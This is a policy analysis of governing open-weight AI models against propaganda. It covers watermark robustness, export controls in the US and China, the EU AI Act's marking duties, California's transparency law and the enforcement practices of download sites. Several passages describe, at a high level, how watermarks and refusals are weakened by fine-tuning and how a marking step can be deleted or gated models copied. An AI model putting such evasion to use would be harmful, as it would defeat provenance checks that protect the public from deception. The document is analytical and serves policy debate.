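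A hosted provider can add the pattern while its model generates text. Someone who has downloaded a model can use software that omits this step, so the developer has to train the model itself to produce the pattern. Further training can then weaken it. In *OpenMarkX* (2025), a detector set to wrongly flag 5% of unmarked texts caught 70% of marked texts after 300 steps of fine-tuning, but only 37% after 1,500. The best earlier methods caught 48% and 23%. In the earlier example of 10,000 articles, 100 of them machine-written, the OpenMarkX detector would find 37 of the 100 after 1,500 steps instead of 95, with the same 495 false alarms.

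Newer watermarks are more durable. People often merge two or more models to combine their abilities, which erased earlier watermarks. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) describes one that survived several rounds of merging. *OpenStamp* (2026) places the watermark in the model's last layer, which converts its calculations into words, and reports better resistance to both paraphrasing and fine-tuning than earlier methods. It leaves detection with statistical guarantees to future work. Without such guarantees, a platform would struggle to justify removing an account because of a watermark alone.

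Developers cannot add a watermark to copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so a propagandist can use an older model even if the law requires watermarks in new ones. Watermarks may be more useful to investigators than to platforms. Recorded Future had to guess which Llama version CopyCop was using, and a surviving watermark could have identified it.

### The UK AI Security Institute's list

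The UK AI Security Institute sorts the available methods by where they act, and considers none of them a guarantee.

| Where the method acts | Methods |
| --- | --- |
| Inside the model | Filtered training data; training that resists tampering; marks that identify a model |
| Alongside the model | Watermarks and metadata in the output; filters and monitoring tools |
| The developer's decisions | Audits with full access to the weights; public documentation; staged release; identity checks; withdrawing and replacing a model; keeping a high-risk model closed |

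The institute rates filtered training data and full-access audits as two of the most important. Filtering would do little against propaganda, for the reasons above. Audits could help more, because auditors with the weights can retrain a model as an attacker would and measure the result. The auditors would have to test for disinformation, which OpenAI did not do for gpt-oss. The institute has already helped run large persuasion experiments, so methods for such tests exist.

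Withdrawing a model can slow its spread, but the developer has little time to act before others copy it, as happened with VibeVoice. Keeping the weights closed prevents downloads, but open models are about three months behind closed ones, so another developer may soon publish something comparable.

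## Control over the release and export of weights: the United States and China

A government can sometimes stop a developer from releasing a model's weights if it has authority over the developer and acts before the weights are published. It can require a licence, examine the model first, insist on release in stages or only to approved users, or treat the weights as a controlled export.

American officials considered most of these measures in 2024. In his October 2023 executive order on AI, President Joe Biden had directed the Commerce Department to study openly released weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) received 332 public comments and published its conclusions the following July in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

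### NTIA's three options

The chapter *Policy Approaches* described limiting the publication of certain models as the most restrictive option. The government could ban their wide distribution, control their export, license the firms that receive them, or require staged release, as OpenAI had tried with GPT-2. Supporters argued that this would keep dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, from people who could not build such a model themselves. But if other countries able to build such models did not also restrict them, the risks would remain despite US restrictions, and investment and skilled people might move abroad.

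NTIA's second option was to monitor models and prepare to act. This would preserve the benefits of open weights in the meantime, but it would cost the government money and require companies to disclose information they might prefer to keep private. The third was to leave developers alone or actively support open models, for example through subsidies. That would burden developers least, but officials would learn less about emerging risks.

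NTIA found opinion divided on whether open models add to the disinformation risk that closed models already pose. It accepted that people were already using open models to make disinformation, and that many observers expected open models to let more people try. It also cited researchers who doubted that the cost of writing was what limited such campaigns. NTIA thought much depended on whether a larger volume of material would overwhelm the platforms that distribute it.

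One of its examples, the New Hampshire robocall, came from a closed voice model. In another, campaigners in India for Prime Minister Narendra Modi and other politicians used open models to make videos that addressed voters by name. Some people feared that voters would mistake the videos for real ones, but some accounts after the election found that AI had mainly helped politicians speak to voters in the country's 22 official languages.

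NTIA was more certain about AI-made sexual images of children and non-consenting adults than about disinformation. It concluded that open models increase the risk of such images, partly because closed providers can block requests for them. The difference makes sense because propaganda needs an audience, whereas a sexual image can harm its victim even if few people see it.

NTIA decided that the evidence neither justified restrictions nor permanently ruled them out. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *NTIA Report Reveals Support for Open AI Models* quotes the agency as saying that the government "should not restrict the wide availability of model weights" at this time. NTIA advised officials to collect evidence, measure how quickly open models catch up with closed ones, set thresholds, and consider restrictions if a model crossed them.

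NTIA acknowledged that, under this plan, proof of danger may arrive after a dangerous model has been released, because researchers mostly study models that are already public. It suggested watching the leading closed models for early warnings, since open models tend to match them within months or years. The lag is now about three months, so officials would have little time to respond.

NTIA's scope was also poorly suited to dealing with propaganda. The executive order concerned models with at least tens of billions of parameters, and NTIA left out those with fewer than 10 billion. CopyCop's operators probably used a Llama model with 8 billion. NTIA recognised that small models were catching up with older, larger ones, but a rule with the same scope would not have covered that Llama model.

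### Costs to research, competition and speech

Restrictions on weights would make some research impossible for outsiders. Hackenburg and colleagues could isolate the effect of model size on persuasion because they could give open-weight models of many sizes the same training. One comment to NTIA described researchers who used the weights of a small Mistral model to cut the computing needed for fine-tuning by a factor of ten. Giving approved researchers access could preserve some of this work, but probably not all. The two Brown students who replicated GPT-2 had no experience in language modelling and might not have been approved.

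The harm to competition is harder to estimate. NTIA compared AI models to television shows, which are expensive to make and cheap to copy, and noted that such markets tend to favour a few large firms. Meta alone expected to spend more than $7 billion on AI chips in 2024, while the proposed budget for a national AI research facility was $2.6 billion over six years. Open weights let a small company build a product without training a model, though NTIA doubted that they would change the market for the most advanced models much.

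That market now looks more competitive. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (August 2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic faced cheaper Chinese rivals, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, whose models customers could run themselves. An American ban on open releases would therefore remove some of these rivals' American competition and leave their own models available.

Stability AI and Google both stood to gain from the points they made in their comments to NTIA, though this does not make either point wrong. Stability AI, which publishes models, stressed the savings for small businesses. Google, which publishes some models but keeps its most advanced ones closed, listed disinformation among the harms that open models could accelerate.

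Several commenters also argued that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the publication of weights, as some courts had found for source code. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has argued that no such general right exists. The comparison with source code is imperfect because programmers read code to learn how a program works, but a person can learn almost nothing from reading a file of weights.

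A restriction aimed at disinformation would probably be harder to defend in court than one aimed at biological weapons, because American law protects much false political speech. Officials would also have to decide which political texts are too dangerous for a model to write, often about disputes in which their own government takes a side.

### The marginal-risk argument

NTIA judged open models by their marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) had developed this test into a framework and found existing research insufficient to establish how much open models added to several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons.

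*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the framework's six steps. The table applies them to Musser's example of a government that wants ten million short posts and has people check each one.

| Step | Applied to this campaign |
| --- | --- |
| Specify the threat | A well-funded office posts through fake accounts |
| Assess the risk without open models | The office can use hosted models or pay about $3.65 million for handwritten posts |
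| Assess the existing defences | Platforms remove accounts, and AI providers ban users they detect |
| Estimate what open weights add | The cost falls to about $1.04 million, with no AI provider watching |
| Assess how hard the added risk is to defend against | Platforms can still remove accounts, but AI providers can no longer help |
| State the uncertainties | Other languages, private conversations and fully automated campaigns may differ |

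The estimate depends heavily on whether it covers all open models or only the next one. The open model in Musser's example already saves the office $2.6 million compared with handwriting. A new open model that raised the share of usable posts from 70% to 75% would save another $70,000. Even one that produced only usable posts would save only about $310,000 more than the existing model. Almost all the savings therefore come from models that have already been released and cannot be withdrawn, which is a strong argument against restricting the next release to prevent this kind of campaign.

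The argument is weaker for conversations. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, the open DeepSeek model changed opinions about 69% as much as the closed Claude model did. If those estimates are right, a new open model that matched Claude would be about 45% more persuasive per conversation than DeepSeek. A propagandist who talks to people privately might gain a lot from such a release.

Measures of cost and persuasiveness also leave out the evidence that investigators lose when a group like Dark Clark writes its memos with an open model. Any estimate of marginal risk should include this loss, though it is hard to quantify. Much of it has already happened, because an open model capable of writing such memos is available today.

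NTIA cautioned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to distribute another. The marginal test helps predict what restricting one model would achieve, but, as with gpt-oss, it does not limit the total risk from a series of releases.

### Release by tiers

A developer can give different people different kinds of access to a model, rather than publishing it fully or keeping it completely secret. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, proposed that openness should depend on demonstrated safety. Most models could still be open to everyone. If a model exceeded a risk threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer would let only approved researchers download it, much as medical databases do with sensitive records. Others could use it in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous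 to release openly.

The researchers wanted government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds with help from specialists in each field. Their detailed examples concern biology, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. A threshold for disinformation would be harder to set, because the same ability helps a covert propagandist and a charity writing an appeal. A regulator could measure how far a model shifts opinions in conversation, but the score would not distinguish honest persuasion from deception.

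Approved downloads can leak, as LLaMA did. The operator of a sandbox can end access at any time, but researchers may be unable to retrain the model as an attacker would, and someone has to pay to maintain the sandbox.

A tiered system also needs agreement between developers. Özcan and colleagues point to Anthropic's 2025 warning that its closed Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek's open-weight R1 model scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure the dangers in Anthropic's warning, but the comparison shows that one company's caution achieves little if another publishes a model of similar ability. Binding rules could solve this within a country, but developers elsewhere could ignore them.

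### American policy since 2025

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued an export rule that covered model weights for the first time. It required a licence to send the weights of certain closed models abroad, with exceptions for some companies from allied countries. The rule applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold only the largest training runs would reach.

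The rule exempted published weights, so a company could need permission to send a model to one foreign customer but not to post it online for everyone. The reasoning was that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. The rule also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best published one, so each advance in open models, including foreign ones, would have reduced the number of American models under control.

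The rule could have made it harder for a foreign government to obtain the strongest closed weights through a business deal, but it would not have affected Llama, which was already public. It never took full effect because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. President Donald Trump had already revoked Biden's executive order in January.

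The new administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, favoured open models, partly because the administration wanted to gain international influence by having other countries build on American ones. The plan left the decision to publish with the developer, but proposed to help start-ups and researchers get computing power and to encourage small businesses to adopt open models. It also told the government's standards agency to remove references to misinformation from its voluntary guide to AI risks. NTIA had wanted officials to watch a range of risks from open weights, and this change gave them less reason to include disinformation.

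In June 2026, the Trump administration issued an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which the government would get access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but in October the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* described the result as licensing in practice. OpenAI had initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the Commerce Department had used its export powers against Anthropic.

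Early access would be especially valuable for an open-weight model, because problems discovered after publication cannot be fixed. Thirty days might be enough to remove a model's refusals and run a small persuasion experiment with paid participants. But The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, so it is unclear whether anyone tests for disinformation or what happens if a developer of open models declines to take part.

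### The June 2026 recall

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. A Chinese trade bulletin, the Shenzhen Commerce Development Promotion Centre's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), described the order as a ban on foreign entities using two AI models. The models returned on 1 July. The case is relevant to propaganda only because of how the withdrawal worked.

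Anthropic could comply with the order because it and its cloud partners hosted the models. The government had legal authority over Anthropic and only had to deal with a handful of companies. Recalling a published model would involve everyone who had a copy, many of them unknown and outside American jurisdiction. If Anthropic had published the weights on 11 June, the order could have shut down its own service while other people continued to run the models.

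Because the models were hosted, the government could also restrict them, reconsider and restore access, and customers lost less than three weeks of use. With published weights, the government has to decide before release, when it has the least evidence.

This is a good reason to keep a model hosted while its risks are uncertain, as staged release does. However, a propagandist could still have used a downloaded model during the 19 days.

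### China's draft export controls

The Chinese government has more influence than the US government over the best open-weight models, because Chinese companies make most of them. It has been reluctant to choose between openness and control. Webster notes that in a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable. The same month, the research firm Trivium China discussed reports that the commerce ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about export controls, which could change how Chinese companies release weights.

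On 16 October, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports, in areas that include large models and agents. The draft, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), excludes technology already public through open-source release or academic papers. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents the draft as part of China's competition with the United States.

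The draft is not very strict about new open releases. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, Xie and Huang (2026) quoted a ministry spokesperson as saying that open-source releases of AI technology would qualify for automatic licensing and similar conveniences, so a company could generally export as soon as it had filed. The spokesperson also said that most AI technology would remain free to export.

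| How a Chinese company offers a restricted model abroad | Treatment under the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Publishes it as open source | Export, with automatic licensing available |
| Installs it on a foreign customer's computers | Export, needs a licence |
| Runs it in the company's own cloud abroad | Export, with automatic licensing available |
| Sells access through an API, website or app | Not an export of the model |
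| Supplies a lightweight version for a user's own device | Not an export of the model |

The ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, so API access falls outside the rules because the model stays where it is. The treatment of lightweight models matters more for propaganda, because the draft would not treat supplying one as an export, and a small model on a personal computer was apparently enough for CopyCop.

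The security concerns raised by the ministry's spokesperson were also about attacks on critical infrastructure, defence industries and government computer systems, rather than disinformation. Under the draft, companies could not export technology that uses AI to generate malicious code, and would need a licence to export technology that uses AI to help find software flaws. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) adds that the rules would ban exports of models trained on China's "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data", whatever their size. These provisions could block some open releases because of a model's training data or its ability to help attack computer systems, but apparently not because it can write persuasive disinformation.

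Companies already have to register before exporting a listed technology, even though the list is still a draft. They must name the recipient, the destination country, the technology and its use. These requirements suit a sale to one customer better than a public download, which has no fixed recipient and can end up in any country. The ministry would learn little about who later used the model, even from a complete registration.

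So far, registration does not seem to have stopped open releases. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV said in October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained rights to open-source their models and license them abroad. Neither company immediately responded to questions from Reuters. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 19 days after the notice.

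The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final list by early December. Once companies are used to filing before a release, the government could replace automatic approval with a real review, and could do so quickly if relations with the United States worsened or a model caused serious harm.

### A capable model published abroad

The hardest case for all these tools is a capable model that a company in another country publishes and people quickly copy around the world. The company might not use a central website. Mistral, for example, released its Mixtral model through BitTorrent, which people had already used to spread LLaMA.

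| Tool | Before publication | Once copies have spread |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American licence or review | Can stop or delay an American developer, but has little hold on a foreign one | No control over the copies |
| Staged release | Gives platforms time to prepare, if the developer agrees | No further effect |
| Approved downloads | Limit who gets the files, at some risk of a leak | No further effect |
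| The January 2025 American export rule | Exempted models that a developer chose to publish | Exempted published weights |
| China's draft export controls | Could stop a Chinese developer, though open releases can get automatic licences | Exclude technology already in public |
| A ban on using the model at home | No effect on the release | Binds law-abiding companies in that country |

The last of these is a likely response to a foreign release. Trivium China reported in July that Washington was moving to restrict the spread of Chinese open models in the United States. Such restrictions might protect American companies from insecure software, but a propagandist in St Petersburg could still download the same models and would have no reason to obey American rules.

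NTIA observed that people usually run very large models in commercial data centres, which a government can identify and serve with legal demands. A government could therefore make the largest open models somewhat harder to use, at least where the data centres' owners cooperate. But small models need no data centre, and they are good enough for much of the work propagandists do.

Only the developer's own government can reliably prevent a model's weights from being published in the first place. In early December 2026, China's government therefore had more power over the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, than the US government did. By Raschka's measure, Kimi was 84 days ahead of Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model. If China had blocked Kimi's release, it would have set propagandists back by at most 84 days of progress, and probably less, because older Chinese models would still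 have been available. Blocking Ergo would not have set them back, because they could have used Kimi instead.

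## Duties on developers and download sites: the European Union and California

The European Union and California allow developers to publish weights, but place duties on the companies that build, license or host AI models. The duty most relevant to disinformation is marking AI-made content so that software can recognise it. Most of these rules were in force by December 2026, and California's rule for download sites takes effect on 1 January 2027.

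### What open models escape in the EU

The EU's AI Act distinguishes models from systems. A model is the trained network, and a system is a product built on it, such as a chatbot or a website that makes pictures. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

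A developer who publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties but not the other two. The exemption is fairly narrow. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it allows only research use or requires companies with very many users to get separate permission. Meta's Llama licences contain a condition of the second kind. The exemption hardly matters for disinformation, because none of the four duties would hinder a propagandist.

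A developer loses the exemption if the model poses what the Act calls "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. The developer must then test the model adversarially, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A voluntary code published in July 2025 lists the manipulation of large populations among the risks these developers should assess. OpenAI's framework had no such category when the company tested gpt-oss, so the European rules give a developer more reason to test for disinformation before release.

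The threshold is too high to cover the kind of model that CopyCop probably used. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 7.2 × 10^23 operations, about a fourteenth of the threshold. The same estimate for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 is about 3.6 × 10^25, well above the threshold. A developer can therefore release a small model that is good enough for rewriting news without having to assess its use in propaganda.

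### The marking duty in Article 50

Article 50 of the AI Act applies to AI systems whatever their licence. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can read. The duty started on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

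The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the marking duty applies to open models. A developer who publishes only a model has no marking duty, though the Commission encourages developers to build marks in. A company that turns the model into an app or website under its own name is a provider and must mark its output. The company can rely on a mark from the model's developer, but it remains responsible for showing that the mark meets the legal standard.

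The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The guidelines also leave some doubt about releases that combine weights with ready-to-run software. Such a release may well be a complete system, in which case the developer must mark its output. A developer could avoid this duty by publishing only the weights and letting others write the software.

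Providers must also give people a way to check for the mark. Together, the marking and checking tools must be effective, reliable, compatible with other companies' tools and robust, including against deliberate attacks. These requirements apply only as far as is technically feasible, and providers do not have to use techniques that are not yet available. That limit probably matters most for text, where a watermark is hard to detect in a short post and further training of the model can weaken it.

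Article 50 places separate duties on deployers, the people and organisations that use a system. They must visibly label deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-made images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it (a spell-check does not count) and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

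Chatbots have to reveal that they are AI unless this is obvious. The European Commission includes social media bots and AI agents that write to people under this rule. It may be the most useful rule against conversational persuasion, since people in the British experiments did not know whether they were talking to a machine. A company selling ready-made agents would have to design them to identify themselves, and a propagandist would have to remove that feature or build an agent from downloaded parts.

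Private individuals are exempt from the labelling duties. The Commission's examples include a person who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media. The exemption ends if the person works for an organisation or regularly earns money from the activity. Under the AI Act, a paid propagandist would therefore have to label a deepfake that an unpaid supporter could post without a label.

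National authorities do most of the enforcement and can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

### The code of practice

Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling. The European Commission published the final version on 10 June 2026, less than eight weeks before the duties began, as Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) reports. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the code adequate, so signatories can rely on it when a regulator asks how they comply. Companies that do not sign have to show compliance another way and may face more requests for information.

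Following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act — Transparency Obligations for AI-Generated Content (Article 50)* (2026). The code still helps an honest company understand what a regulator expects, but a covert operator has no reason to sign it because signing would reveal its identity.

### California's hidden marks

California passed its AI Transparency Act, Senate Bill 942, in 2024. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) postponed the Act's start from January to August 2026 and added duties for download sites and social media platforms. On 30 September 2026, less than two months after the Act took effect, Senate Bill 1000 rewrote much of it, with immediate effect.

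The Act now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. Until September, it covered only producers whose systems had more than a million monthly visitors or users. That test suited websites better than downloaded models, whose developers cannot count the people running them.

Providers must put a hidden mark in images, video and audio. According to the text of the new law published by CalMatters (2026), the mark must identify the provider, the system and its version, give the date and time, include a unique identifier, and record whether the system created or altered the content. It must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". Providers must offer a free tool that reads the mark, or direct users to someone else's. They no longer have to offer users a visible label (Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*,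 2026).

The Act does not require marks in text, so it would have had no effect on CopyCop's rewritten articles or the social media posts in Musser's cost model.

These requirements are hard to meet with downloadable weights, even for images. A developer can train a model to leave a fixed pattern in every picture, but that pattern cannot record when a particular picture was made, so separate software has to add the date. The first public version of Stable Diffusion also used separate software to add its watermark. Fernandez and colleagues observed in *The Stable Signature* (2023) that a user could disable it by removing one line of code.

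The duty applies only "to the extent it is technically feasible". A developer of open weights could argue that a permanent mark with all these details is not feasible, and might be right. If courts agreed, the Act would require the least from developers whose models are easiest to use without supervision. A stricter reading could make it unlawful to offer many open image models in California. No published decision has settled the question.

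### From contracts to warnings

Under the original Act, a provider that licensed its system to another company had to require that company, by contract, to keep the marking feature. If the provider learned that a licensee had disabled the feature, it had 96 hours to revoke the licence, as TechInformed explained when the Act took effect.

Since 30 September, a provider has had to tell licensees about their legal duties when it grants the licence. If the provider learns that an identifiable licensee has altered the system so that it no longer complies, it must end the licence or send a warning within 72 hours. A licensee who receives a warning has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and to report back. If the licensee neither fixes the system nor stops using it, or fails to report back, the provider must inform the state's Attorney General.

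The warning procedure gives an honest business time to correct a mistake. It will rarely affect someone who has downloaded a model anonymously, because the law applies only to licensees the provider can identify and explicitly exempts providers from having to monitor or investigate what licensees do.

### The duty on download sites

From 1 January 2027, Assembly Bill 853 will forbid download sites to "knowingly make available" a generative AI system that does not place the required marks. The ban applies to any website or app that lets Californians download source code or model weights, whether or not it charges. California goes further than the EU, where a site that only hosts a model has no duty under Article 50.

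Much will depend on the meaning of "knowingly". The law does not require sites to test the models they host, and testing all of them would take a lot of work. A site that receives a detailed complaint about one model would find it harder to claim it did not know. This could work somewhat like copyright takedowns, in which hosts generally act after someone reports a file.

The rule also has no exception for models published before 2027. A site may therefore have to decide what to do about older image models whose developers never built in a mark and no longer maintain them. Someone could add marking software to the download, but the user could remove it.

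Penalties are $5,000 per violation. For providers and large social media platforms, each day counts as a separate violation, so a provider that ignored the law for a year could owe about $1.8 million. The sentence that creates the daily penalty does not mention download sites, but a prosecutor might count each unlawful model as a separate violation, so a site with 1,000 of them could owe $5 million.

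### One image model, from release to fake photograph

Suppose a company in Berlin publishes the weights of an image generator, along with software that adds a hidden mark. A download site in San Francisco hosts the files. A user in France deletes the marking step, makes a fake photograph of a candidate taking a bribe, and posts it on a large social media platform. The table shows who is responsible for what, using the California rules that will apply from January 2027.

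| Step | European Union | California |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company publishes the model | Must mark output if the release is a complete system; no duty for weights alone | Must include a hidden mark where feasible; $5,000 a day if it does not |
| The site hosts it | No duty under Article 50 | Liable if it knows the system does not place marks |
| The user deletes the marking step | No labelling duty until the user publishes something | If the user counts as a licensee, must restore the step or stop using the model within 96 hours of a warning |
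| The user posts the picture | Must label it if acting professionally; exempt if acting privately | No duty to label it under this Act |
| The platform shows the picture | Encouraged to preserve marks | Must look for standard marks, show what it finds and not knowingly remove them |

The company and the site probably broke no rule, because the model they distributed marked its output. The user may have broken one, but the company can't warn them without first identifying them, and California would have little practical power over someone in France. The platform won't find a mark when it checks for one.

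The result would be similar if the user kept the marking software but removed the mark from the finished picture. A draft of California's Assembly Bill 853 would have banned tools made mainly to remove hidden marks, but the final version has no such ban. The licensee rules do not cover this case either, because they concern changes to the system.

The law has more effect if the user uploads the altered model for others. In California the user then probably counts as a provider, since the Act covers anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a publicly accessible system. The download site becomes liable once it knows that the altered version does not mark its output. In the EU, a user who turned the model into a service under their own name would have to mark its output. Public redistribution is easier to police than private use because people can report the web page and a company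 can remove it.

### What download sites do on their own

Download sites had their own rules long before these laws. Hugging Face's content guidelines prohibit deceptive material such as disinformation, as well as sexual content made without the consent of the people it shows. Such rules work best against models whose purpose is obviously harmful.

In 2022, Hugging Face applied its rules to an obvious case, a model that a researcher had fine-tuned on 4chan posts. It first restricted downloads and then disabled them, but people had downloaded the model more than a thousand times by then.

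A developer can also gate a model on Hugging Face, so that users have to log in, share their contact details and accept the developer's terms to get the files. The developer can choose to approve each request by hand. Gating creates a record of who asked for the files but does not prevent copying. Other users have offered ungated copies of Meta's gated Llama 2 on Hugging Face.

The best data on how well sites enforce their terms come from *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a University of Oxford study. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt examined the public descriptions of models on Hugging Face and Civitai, a site popular with people who make AI images. They found almost 35,000 downloadable models made to imitate particular people, most of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded these models almost 15 million times since November 2022.

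The study is mainly about sexual imagery, not political deception. Women were the targets of 96% of the models, and many descriptions signalled an intention to make intimate pictures without consent. The figures therefore don't measure how many propagandists use these sites, but they show that the sites hosted a very large number of models that Hawkins and colleagues considered in breach of the sites' terms.

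Most of the models in the study were small add-ons to a general image generator such as Stable Diffusion or Flux. Making one could take as little as 20 pictures of the person, 15 minutes and a home computer with a 24-gigabyte graphics card. Photographs of politicians are plentiful, so a propagandist could easily make an add-on instead of downloading one. Removing the existing add-ons from download sites would therefore inconvenience casual users more than a funded operation.

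Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies, but users had already begun to save copies. Two months later, Maiberg reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* (404 Media, 2025) that more than 5,000 models from Civitai had reappeared on Hugging Face as part of an organised effort to archive them.

If the Oxford researchers and Maiberg were counting roughly the same kind of model, about one in seven had reappeared on one other site. The comparison is crude because the counts used different methods and dates, and people may have posted other copies where nobody looked. The ban may still have reduced impulsive abuse by making these models harder to find.

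The episode also suggests that payment companies can change a site's policy faster than the site's own terms do. Their pressure works only on sites that need to take payments, and a volunteer archive may not need to.

### Foreign sites and private copies

Both sets of rules formally apply to foreigners. The AI Act covers a provider outside the EU if people use its system's output there, apart from incidental or unauthorised use. It covers a foreign deployer that expects its material to reach the EU, for instance because it posts a deepfake on the open internet. CopyCop's operators would easily meet this test because they run websites for German and French readers. Since they also run their own system, they would probably be both provider and deployer, and would have to both mark and label their material.

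Fines are hard to collect from operators abroad. A German regulator has little power over an operator in Russia backed by military intelligence. California's rule also covers any site that offers weights to Californians, but the state would struggle to enforce it against a Chinese download site, and a BitTorrent link has no operator to fine. A smaller foreign site might block visitors from places with strict rules, as the American site Civitai did to British visitors in July 2025 in response to the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act. People can get around such a block with a VPN, as ChatGPT users in Russia did.

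Marking rules cannot be enforced on private copies because nobody inspects home computers to check whether their image generators add a mark. The rules can therefore raise the share of AI-made pictures that carry a mark, but mostly among pictures made by people who are not trying to deceive anyone.

### Small developers and unmarked pictures

People who try to obey the rules bear the cost of compliance. California's new definition has no minimum size, so it appears to include a student who publishes an image model as a hobby. The student would need a marking method that meets industry standards and a free verification tool, which can be a third party's. Large companies can afford this more easily. EU regulators can consider a company's size when they set fines, but this only partly solves the problem.

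A widely used mark could also mislead people about pictures that lack one. In a statement included in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), the senator behind Senate Bill 1000 argued that visible labels imply that unlabelled content is authentic and labelled content is suspect, even when neither is true. He also acknowledged that some marks could not yet survive deliberate attacks or ordinary changes such as file compression.

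From 2028, California will also require makers of new cameras and phones sold in the state to embed hidden information about the device in real photographs by default, as far as is feasible. This may be more useful against disinformation than marking AI pictures, because news agencies have an incentive to preserve proof that their photographs are real, while propagandists have an incentive to remove proof that a picture is fake. But old cameras will remain in use for many years, and until they are replaced, the absence of this information will be little evidence that a picture is fake.

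### Operators within reach of the law

The EU's labelling duty is most promising against commercial operators inside the EU, such as the French advertising agency behind the fake local news sites in Anthropic's report. If the agency publishes AI-written articles on public affairs today, it must either label them or have someone review them properly and take legal responsibility for them.

Neither option suits a covert network. A label on every article would make the sites look less like local newspapers. Reviewing the nearly 9,000 articles already published would take almost 1,500 hours at ten minutes each. Review would also require responsibility for the content to be accepted by a person or company, whom investigators could then try to identify. The agency could ignore the law, but unlike CopyCop's operators it has an office, clients and a bank account in a country where a regulator can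 fine it. The regulator can do so whether the agency uses Claude or a downloaded model, because the duty to label depends on what the agency publishes.
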